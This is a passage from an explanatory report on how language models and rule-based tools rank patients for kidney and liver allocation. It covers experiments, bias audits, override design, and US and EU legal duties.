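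Dickerson and colleagues treat this strict ordering as a weakness, though US kidney allocation, which uses ordered categories, works in much the same way. The OPTN publishes those categories, but a hospital would discover a model's ordering only by testing it on many pairs of patients.

### Coin flips and blame

The researchers also repeated the 14 pairs with a third option, flipping a coin. People used it across most of the pairs, but the models rarely did. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, though much less often than people did. Replacing the coin with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference.

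Newer models seemed to do the opposite when the patients differed only in blame for their illness. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and ran seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, for 19 versions in all. One patient had smoked, drunk heavily or abused drugs, which may have contributed to their kidney failure, but had since stopped. The other had no such habit. The doctor said both could expect the same recovery and life expectancy.

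Of the people in the original study, 67.6% gave the kidney to the patient without the habit, 3.2% gave it to the other patient and the rest chose at random. The models chose at random in 82.6% of trials. They also rated a decision based on the habit as more unfair than people did (5.6 versus 3.9 on a seven-point scale). Some models were exceptions, such as Llama 4 Scout, which almost always chose the patient without the habit.

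When language models choose who should get a kidney, their choices partly reflect a milder judgment of patients' responsibility than people make. In the experiment that asked for this choice, the models held patients less responsible for their kidney failure than people did (3.9 compared with 5.2 out of 7). Hosseini and colleagues conclude instead that models hold patients responsible much as people do but don't let this affect who gets the kidney. In a related set of questions, the models and people did give nearly identical ratings of patients' responsibility for their habits (4.43 and 4.42 out of 5).

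Accounting for this doesn't eliminate the gap. When the patient with the habit had known the risks, the models rated their responsibility for the kidney failure 5.1 on average, about the same as people's overall average, but still chose the patient without the habit in only 24.2% of trials. That share fell to 7.5% when the patient with the habit had no easy way to learn about the risks, whereas people's ratings hardly depended on what the patient knew.

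Some of the preference for chance came from asking the questions in a single conversation. When the researchers asked each question in a new conversation, without the earlier scenarios and answers, random choices fell from 83% to 64%. The wording of the random option mattered less. In a check on five models, the models chose "decide randomly" in 79.3% of answers, and "flip a coin" in 73.5% when the researchers offered that instead.

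Hosseini and colleagues attribute the contrast with the earlier coin-flip result to the facts in each scenario, since the models would use age and dependents to choose between patients but generally not past blame. This is plausible, but only Llama 3.3 was in both studies, so changes in training could also explain part of the contrast.

### Training models to answer like people

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples, brought models closer to people's choices. Using 40 decisions from each of 132 people, Dickerson and colleagues trained four open models on each person's first 30 decisions and tested them on the last ten. Before fine-tuning, the models predicted between 54% and 58% of the choices correctly, not much better than guessing. The best one, Qwen 3 14B, improved from 58.0% to 76.7%. But a simple decision tree trained on the same decisions got 77.6%,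 so using a language model had no advantage for this task.

The fine-tuned models also began to choose the coin flip, but more than 60% of their coin flips were for pairs in which the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the coin flips that people made. A tool that deferred to doctors at the right overall rate but on the wrong cases would waste their time on easy decisions and make the hard ones itself.

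Interviews suggest why choices alone are a poor guide to what people think. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, asked 20 members of the US public to explain their reasoning about who should get a kidney. Participants often used the same fact for different reasons:

- **Waiting time** was a sign of urgency for some, a measure of suffering for others and a matter of fairness for those who wanted the longest-waiting patient to go first. A few gave it weight only after about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients live an average of five to ten years on dialysis.
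- **Dependents** counted for some people only as a yes-or-no question. Others cared mainly about young children, and some thought it unfair to disadvantage people who had none.

Half the participants used cutoffs or other rules of this kind. A model that adds a fixed amount for each dependent or year of waiting would misrepresent how they decide, even if it predicted many of their choices. Four of the 20 participants changed an opinion during the interview, and six were unsure about some judgments. The sample is too small to estimate how common these patterns are, but it shows that a person's first answer may not be their considered view.

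### Ranking a whole list

A choice between two patients is much simpler than a match run. Murray and colleagues used real OPTN records to test three models on 20 donor kidneys, each with a different list of 15 compatible patients. One task was to pick the best candidate, and the other was to rank all 15. The researchers repeated each task 15 times per kidney, changing the order of the patients.

To compare groups across whole rankings, they used Borda scores, which come from voting theory. On a list of *m* patients, the patient in place *k* gets *m* − *k* points. With four patients, first place is worth three points and last place none. Suppose a model ranks two women and two men for each of two kidneys:

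| Place | Points | First kidney | Second kidney |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Woman | Man |
| 2 | 2 | Man | Man |
| 3 | 1 | Man | Woman |
| 4 | 0 | Woman | Woman |

Women and men each get one first place, but the women average (3 + 0 + 1 + 0)/4 = 1 point and the men average (2 + 1 + 3 + 2)/4 = 2. The lower places matter because hospitals often refuse a kidney for the top patient.

In the real data, 41% of the candidates were white, and the average score on a list of 15 is 7. The table shows the results for white candidates when the models had all the facts and when the researchers left out blood type, height and weight.

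| Model | First choices, all facts | Average points, all facts | First choices, some facts left out | Average points, some facts left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40% | 6.30 | 16% | 6.38 |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 6.53 | 18% | 6.33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 27% | 6.51 | 47% | 6.94 |

Claude's first choices went from proportionate to very lopsided, while white candidates' average score barely changed. An audit of first choices alone would have missed white candidates' slightly low average ranking in one version and exaggerated the change in the other. All the candidates were already compatible with the kidney, so it is worrying that leaving out three facts about compatibility could change the first choices so much.

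Murray and colleagues conclude that all three models ranked Asian and female candidates higher when these facts were missing, but in their own data Gemini's average score fell from 8.25 to 5.96 for Asian candidates and from 7.64 to 6.99 for women.

These gaps don't prove that a model was biased. There were only 25 Asian candidates, and repeating the same lists doesn't add patients. Groups may also differ in waiting time or distance from the donor, which can legitimately affect rank. Murray and colleagues compared the results with each group's share of the candidates. The order that OPTN policy gave the same patients would have been a better benchmark, since a gap that also appears there comes from the rule.

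### Supposed AI feedback and people's own choices

A model that only advises could still affect who gets a kidney by influencing the person who decides. *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Chan, Doyle and colleagues, 2020) tested a related effect with false feedback. The researchers told participants that an AI model had assessed their values, but assigned the assessments at random. Some participants read that they cared more about patients' life expectancy than about dependents, and others read the reverse. Everyone then chose between patients in 20 pairs. In each pair, one patient would live longer and the other had more dependents.

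The table shows how often people chose the patient with the longer life expectancy. The *p*-values compare each group with the people who got no assessment.

| Assessment | Second experiment (322 people) | Third experiment (369 people) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| AI: you favor life expectancy | 56% (*p* = 0.056) | 45% (*p* = 0.15) |
| AI: you favor dependents | 40% (*p* = 0.31) | 42% (*p* = 0.67) |
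| Psychologists: you favor life expectancy | – | 60% (*p* < 0.001) |
| Psychologists: you favor dependents | – | 42% (*p* = 0.75) |

In the first experiment, 91 people made ten choices before getting the assessment and ten afterwards, and the assessment had no detectable effect. Chan and colleagues say they found some evidence that feedback presented as coming from an AI influences people, but none of the AI results reached the usual threshold for significance. Only feedback credited to "expert psychologists" had a clear effect.

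People may have trusted the psychologists more, or the word "expert" may have been enough. If the word was enough, a hospital could give its software more influence by calling it an expert system. But the feedback described the participants' values and didn't recommend a patient. The participants were also members of the public in 2020 or earlier, when few people had used a chatbot. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how a surgeon today would respond to a model's recommendation.

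### Public opinion and the written rule

Most of these studies judge a model by how closely its choices match people's. In an allocation system, the model needs to rank patients in the order given by the codified rule, which can conflict with what people would choose.

One of the 14 pairs consisted of a 32-year-old with two dependents and a 55-year-old with none, neither of whom drank. All nine models chose the younger patient at least 98% of the time. If the 55-year-old had been on dialysis for six years and the 32-year-old for two, the kidney had a KDPI of 30%, and the patients were otherwise equal under OPTN policy, the older patient would get six points and the younger one two, so the older patient would come first. The researchers never gave the models this rule or told them how long the patients had waited, so the models didn't break it. But a model could agree with public opinion on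 every such pair and still get the match run wrong.

Kidney policy gives no points for having avoided smoking or drinking. In the blame experiment, the newer models mostly declined to consider past habits, so they came closer to the official criteria than the public did, although the policy breaks ties by registration date rather than by coin toss. Fine-tuning the models to agree with the majority would have moved them further from the policy.

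Public opinion should have more influence on how officials write the rule than on the choice between two named patients. Keswani and colleagues asked their participants to imagine serving on a hospital committee that was designing the rules. When a model learns its weights from survey answers, patients have no published formula to object to.

A preliminary task by Murray and colleagues is the closest these studies come to testing whether models follow rules. They gave the three models written criteria for deciding whether a kidney suited a patient. The blood types had to be compatible, the heights within 12.5 cm and the weights within 15 kg. The models judged 25 pairs, five times each.

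| Model | Correct with the criteria | Suitable pairs correctly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 84% | 96% |

Ten of the 25 pairs were suitable, so answering "no" every time would have scored 60%. Claude never accepted an unsuitable pair, but it rejected half of the suitable ones, and in a real allocation each wrong rejection would deny a patient the chance of an offer. Adding worked examples raised Claude's accuracy to 87% but lowered GPT-4o's to 75%, whereas a few lines of ordinary code would get every pair right.

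Current models might well make no mistakes on three comparisons like these. Applying actual kidney policy, with its dozens of categories, is much harder, and the criteria in this test came from medical research rather than from the OPTN. None of these studies gave a model the policy itself and compared its ranking with the official match run. Such a test would be fairly easy to score, because the OPTN's software already produces the correct order. It should include facts that the policy ignores, such as a patient having young children, to see whether those facts change the ranking.

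## How a tool should treat a binding rule and a case that does not fit it

A tool could reproduce the official match run perfectly and still rank a patient too low, because the rule can miss a fact about that patient. Its designers have four main options. The tool can apply only the rule, apply the rule and flag possible exceptions for a person to review, recommend departures from the rule, or learn its own ranking from past decisions.

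### One patient, four designs

Viktor, an invented liver patient, has the same blood results as Elena, whose MELD score is 27. He scores 26 because the formula adds 1.33 points for women. But months of illness have wasted his muscles, which produce creatinine, so his creatinine reading of 1.5 makes his kidneys look healthier than they are. A second test that doesn't depend on muscle suggests his kidneys work about as badly as those of a typical man with a reading of 2.2. If the formula used 2.2, Viktor would score 29 and rank above Elena.

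| Design | What the tool does with Viktor | Who gets the first offer |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the rule only | Gives him 26 | Elena |
| Applies the rule and flags exceptions | Gives him 26 and warns his hospital that this may be too low | Elena, unless the review board has already raised his score |
| Recommends departures | Estimates 29 and advises offering him the liver | Viktor, if the OPO follows the advice |
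| Learns from past decisions | Ranks him like similar patients in the past | Depends on how doctors treated those patients |

A tool that only applies the rule is the easiest to check, since anyone with Viktor's results can recompute his score of 26. His hospital can still apply for exception points, but someone there has to notice, without the tool's help, that the rule does not fit his case.

A flag has to come early to be useful. The liver review board can take up to 21 days, while a hospital has only an hour to answer an offer, so the tool should check Viktor's score whenever new blood results arrive. The tool will also raise false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a misleading score, and the tool catches 40 of them but wrongly flags 10% of the other 950. Staff then have to review 135 cases, 95 of which are false alarms. Hospitals also have a reason to act on flags that a score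 is too low and ignore flags that one is too high. If they do, exceptions will push scores upward, and patients at hospitals without the tool will rank lower.

In this case, a tool that recommends departures would be advising the OPO to break the rules. The exception for organs that would otherwise go to waste doesn't apply, because Elena's hospital would take the liver. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ferzana (2026) argues generally for tools that direct scarce care to the patients who would gain most from it. Ferzana simulated an emergency department with 500 patients, 50 scanning slots and 30 monitored beds. Allocating by expected gain produced 18–25% more total benefit than treating patients above a fixed risk threshold, although both policies used equally accurate predictions. The advantage grew as resources became scarcer.

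This result follows partly from the simulation's design, because both policies were scored on a measure that only one of them was designed to maximize. It is also better evidence for changing a rule's aim than for departing from the rule in single cases. The UK's Transplant Benefit Score, for example, is a codified rule that already ranks patients by expected gain.

The United States has a legal way to test recommended departures. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the OPTN may try experimental allocation policies for a limited time if each has a research design and a plan for collecting and analyzing data. Anyone who objects can appeal to the health secretary.

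A tool that learns from past decisions could put Viktor above or below Elena, and it might be impossible to tell why. It might move him up if hospitals often won exceptions for frail men, or down if surgeons often refused livers for frail patients because they feared a poor result. It could also preserve rules that officials have since replaced. Decisions from before July 2023, for example, reflect a MELD formula without albumin or the extra points for women.

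### Arguments for following the rule

Following the rule treats Viktor like every other man with his blood results. It also protects Elena, who has no say in his exception and may never learn of it. But equal scores don't always mean equal risks, and treating Viktor like a muscular man with the same creatinine ignores a difference that matters to his survival. Where many patients share the problem, a better formula can account for the difference and still apply the same rule to everyone. The extra points for women also reached those whose doctors would never have applied for an exception. A new formula could take years, though, which is a problem for Viktor.

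A published formula also gives public reasons for each ranking. Few patients can follow a sum of logarithms, and a short written explanation from a doctor might tell Elena more. But publication lets people outside the system find faults, as Attia and colleagues did with the UK liver score's treatment of tumors. They couldn't have tested a surgeon's private judgment in the same way.

Strict rules make favoritism harder, because an organ procurement organization that must follow the list can't send kidneys to the hospitals it prefers. But hospitals can still influence a ranking through its inputs, as they could when the UK liver score still counted whether a patient was in the hospital. A strict tool therefore needs audits of both the data hospitals enter and the final order.

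The right to contest a decision is usually an argument for rules, because a patient can say that a specific input or coefficient is wrong. That helps little if nobody can change the result, as Sarah Meredith found with the UK liver score. In the United States, anyone may send the health secretary written criticism of an OPTN policy. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network*, the policy stays in effect during the review unless the secretary sees a possible risk to health or safety. Viktor could therefore be right about creatinine and still have the same score next month. A meaningful right to contest includes a working exceptions process, even though exceptions make the rules less strict.

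### Arguments for discretion

The oldest argument for discretion is that general rules can't anticipate every case. Aristotle thought a fair judge should correct a law where its generality makes it go wrong, as the lawmaker would have done if present. Viktor's muscle loss is a good example, since a similar problem with creatinine led the OPTN to adjust MELD for women.

However, the missing facts emerge only for patients whose doctors look for them and write a persuasive application. Elena's case may also have unusual facts that nobody has reported. Frequent exceptions also suggest that the rule needs revising, as with MELD for young children.

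Errors are another reason to let people intervene, but people can correct many of them without departing from the rule. If a clerk had typed Viktor's bilirubin as 1.0 instead of 4.0, the hospital should correct the entry and recalculate the score, which would be following the rule. An error in the formula or software usually affects many people and calls for a corrected list, as at Stanford.

Conditions can also change after officials write a rule. New York had planned its ventilator guidelines for influenza, and then COVID-19 arrived. Doctors at the bedside would probably have seen the problem with the reassessment schedule before the planners did. But if each hospital improvises its own solution, similar patients a few miles apart may get different treatment. Officials can sometimes amend a rule quickly enough to avoid this, as Massachusetts did with its list of illnesses, but amending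 a rule quickly also has risks, as the dispute over the lung score's distance weight shows.

In Viktor's case, these arguments support the flag. It brings the missing fact to people with the authority to judge exceptions, and Elena keeps her place until they decide. The same design would work less well in a ventilator shortage, when a triage officer might get dozens of alerts and have no board to send them to. A tool that applies the rule and a short list of exceptions agreed in advance would probably be safer there.

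### How people use and override such tools

A flag or recommendation helps only if people judge it well. They may accept bad advice because it comes from a computer (automation bias) or reject good advice because it conflicts with their own impression. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* (Bhat, 2026) reports that speakers at the 2026 event repeatedly stressed the importance of clinician oversight, but oversight can introduce errors as well as remove them.

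For *Ethical implications of AI-driven clinical decision support systems on healthcare resource allocation*, Elgin and Elgin (2024) interviewed 23 health professionals in Turkey: ten physicians, six nurses, four administrators and three medical ethicists. All were familiar with AI decision support in clinical settings, though not necessarily for allocating resources. An oncologist worried about "deferring too much to these systems". A nurse manager described overriding the most cost-effective recommendation when experience suggested it wouldn't work for a particular patient.

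Many participants had developed informal safeguards. Some wrote down their reasons for overriding a recommendation, and others asked senior staff to review it. A primary care physician used other data to check the tool's selection of patients, especially in underserved populations. A department head kept track of recommendations that seemed to fit local patients badly and found patterns that staff might otherwise have missed. Participants were content with brief explanations for scheduling and basic inventory, but wanted to understand the reasoning when a decision affected patient care directly.

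They also worried about responsibility. An emergency physician asked whether the doctor, the hospital or the developer would be to blame if a decision based on the tool's advice went wrong. Fear of blame could lead doctors to follow bad advice if they expect to answer for every override, or to reject good advice if they expect to answer for the tool's errors.

The informal safeguards also need scrutiny. A critical care nurse said that staff deliberately adjusted how they used AI to serve their most vulnerable patients first. This may well be fair, but it is an unwritten priority rule, and a patient at another hospital might face the opposite one. Elgin and Elgin set their five themes before the interviews and recruited partly from hospitals that had adopted these tools early. They didn't measure how often participants overrode a tool or whether they were right to. Interviews are a poor way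 to detect automation bias because people who rely too much on a tool may not realize it.

A simple calculation shows when overrides improve accuracy. Suppose a tool answers yes-or-no questions and is right in a share *a* of cases. The person using it catches a share *h* of its errors, but also wrongly overrides a share *f* of its correct answers. The accuracy of the final decisions is:

Accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*h*

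This is higher than the tool's own accuracy only if *a* is below *h*/(*h* + *f*). A doctor who catches 60% of errors and wrongly overrides 10% of correct answers helps only if the tool is right less than about 86% of the time. If the tool is right 80% of the time, the doctor raises accuracy to 84%. If it is right 95% of the time, the same doctor lowers accuracy to 88.5%, because the wrong overrides outnumber the errors caught. In practice, doctors might override a very accurate tool less often, and some errors matter much more than others. A tool can also defer difficult cases, as the Arbitrator does, so that people concentrate on the answers most likely to be wrong.

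In organ allocation, *h* and *f* are hard to measure because the result of the alternative choice is unknown. Results also seem to vary within one system, since heart exceptions looked better justified at Statuses 3 and 4 than at Statuses 1 and 2. Hospitals could measure automation bias more directly by giving staff practice cases with known errors in the tool's advice and counting how many errors they catch.

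### Legal duties and their dates

As of December 2026, the US duties apply, but the main European ones don't yet.

| Law | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| US organ allocation regulation | Offer organs under approved policies and document refusals | Already in force |
| US rule on patient care decision tools | Don't discriminate through the use of a tool | July 5, 2024 |
| Same US rule | Look for tools that use protected traits and reduce the risk of discrimination | May 1, 2025 |
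| EU AI Act, emergency triage tools that aren't medical devices | Requirements for high-risk AI, including human oversight | December 2, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, emergency triage tools that are high-risk as medical devices | Requirements for high-risk AI, including human oversight | August 2, 2028 |

The US Code of Federal Regulations requires the organ match program to rank patients by the official criteria for each organ, so a tool's learned ranking could replace the match run only if the OPTN adopted it as policy. When the health department issued this regulation in 1999, it wrote in the Federal Register that no provision was intended to interfere with the discretion of individual health professionals and patients. In allocation, they exercise this discretion mainly by refusing an organ. The hospital must document its reasons for refusing and keep the document for a year. If it transplants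 an organ into a patient other than the one it was offered for to prevent waste, it must explain why to the OPO and the OPTN.

The regulation also requires the OPTN to give the health secretary data on patients whose medical urgency the system misclassified. Flags for patients like Viktor could provide some of those data. If many frail men had the same problem, the OPTN would have evidence for changing the formula.

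The federal regulation *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (eCFR, 2024) bars health programs that receive federal money from discriminating by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability through any tool that supports clinical decisions. *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that these include non-automated tools such as triage flowcharts. The rule could therefore cover a paper ventilator protocol as well as a language model.

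Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify the tools that use protected traits as inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. This doesn't ban every use of age or sex. The hospitals' search may miss a tool that disadvantages a group through creatinine, which isn't a protected trait, but the general ban on discrimination still applies. In June 2026, HHS (2026), the US health department, announced that a federal court had struck down the regulation's gender-identity provisions but that its core protections remained in effect.

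The same regulation can require a departure from a strict protocol. Health programs must make reasonable modifications to their policies when necessary to avoid disability discrimination, unless the change would fundamentally alter the program. For example, a hospital rationing ventilators might have to stop counting a patient's lifelong inability to speak as a sign of a failing brain. A tool that can't accept such a correction could cause the hospital to break the law.

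The European Union's AI Act classes emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include in this class tools that prioritize patients in emergency departments. Leaving the final decision to a person doesn't by itself change the classification. A flagging tool would probably count as high-risk too, since the Commission includes software that only alerts an emergency call-taker to a life-threatening call. A tool that shows rescuers casualties' locations and body temperatures without ranking them may be exempt.

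The status of organ allocation is less clear. The examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services* don't mention it, though they include software that local authorities use to ration home-care hours. A fixed formula written by people may not count as AI under the Act, whereas the US rule covers even paper tools.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) set the dates in the table. High-risk tools already in use by then come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, but tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A hospital could therefore keep using an older triage tool for years without meeting the new requirements.

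When the oversight duty applies, developers will have to design high-risk tools so that the people overseeing them can understand the tools' limits, stay alert to automation bias and disregard or reverse an output, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. A law that guarantees people can override a tool doesn't settle who may override an allocation rule. If a tool recommends giving Viktor the liver but the OPO follows the rule and offers it to Elena, it has overridden only the tool. If a tool just applies the rule, overriding its output usually means breaking the rule as well.

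### What an override record should contain

For the same reason, a record of overrides needs to list the rule's result and the tool's output separately. Suppose Viktor's hospital acts on the flag and requests a score of 29, two points below the local median. The board approves the score, and Viktor gets the next liver.

| Entry | What to record | Viktor's case |
|---|---|---|
| Rule result | Standard scores and ranks, with the version of the formula | Elena first with 27, Viktor second with 26 |
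| Tool output | The advice and software version, even if nobody acted on it | Creatinine probably misleading, estimated score 29 |
| Reason | A specific code and the evidence for it | Muscle loss, confirmed by a second kidney test |
| Decider | Who decided, when and with what authority | Liver review board, by four votes to one |
| Patients passed over | Who they were and whether their hospitals received an offer | Elena, whose hospital received no offer |
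| Outcome | What happened to the organ, the recipient and those passed over | Viktor alive after a year, Elena transplanted 40 days later |

The entry for patients passed over lets the record show the harm an exception does as well as its benefit. If Elena had died during those 40 days, a record that covered only Viktor would still show the decision as a success.

The reason should be more specific than "Other, specify". The system should add corrections as new entries, with the time and the person's name, instead of replacing the old ones, since OPOs have changed recorded responses to offers. The one-year minimum for keeping a refusal document is too short for studying outcomes, because a patient who misses a kidney may wait several more years for another. The record must also include the flags that staff dismissed, or nobody can tell whether they dismissed the right ones.

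### Comparing override rates between groups

Elgin and Elgin report that some institutions already tracked outcomes in different groups of patients. As an invented example, suppose a review covers 1,000 liver patients with private insurance and 1,000 with public insurance.

| | Private insurance | Public insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Scores flagged as too low | 100 | 150 |
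| Exception requests after a flag | 60 | 45 |
| Requests approved | 48 | 36 |
| Approved, as a share of all patients | 4.8% | 3.6% |
| **Approved, as a share of flagged patients** | **48%** | **24%** |
| Requests, as a share of flagged patients | 60% | 30% |
| Approved, as a share of requests | 80% | 80% |

The share of all patients with an approved exception differs by only 1.2 percentage points between the publicly and privately insured. But more publicly insured patients had a flagged score, and among flagged patients the privately insured were twice as likely to get an exception. The board approved the same share of requests from both groups, so the gap arose when hospitals decided whether to apply. Requiring an automatic request for every flagged patient might close the gap, but changing the board's procedures wouldn't.

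To see whether chance could explain a gap, the reviewer can calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference between two shares, *p*₁ and *p*₂, in groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ flagged patients:

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

Here the difference is 24 percentage points and the interval runs from about 12 to 36, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With a tenth as many patients and the same percentages, the interval would run from about −14 to 62, and the reviewer couldn't tell whether the difference was due to chance. A small hospital might have to combine several years of records or conduct the review jointly with other hospitals.

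Equal approval rates don't prove that the board is treating the groups equally. If hospitals apply only for their sickest publicly insured patients, more than 80% of those requests should succeed. The reviewer should therefore compare how ill the patients were and how many died or became too ill for a transplant after a denial. The flags could also be unequal. Viktor's depended on a second kidney test, and a hospital that rarely orders it for publicly insured patients will miss many of their misleading scores.

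The same record can show which group loses organs when the board grants exceptions. Suppose publicly insured patients would have been first in half of the match runs under the standard formula. If the 84 exceptions each displaced one patient at random, about 42 of the displaced patients would have public insurance. If the actual number is 55, publicly insured patients, who already have more trouble getting livers, are losing a disproportionate share of them to exceptions.
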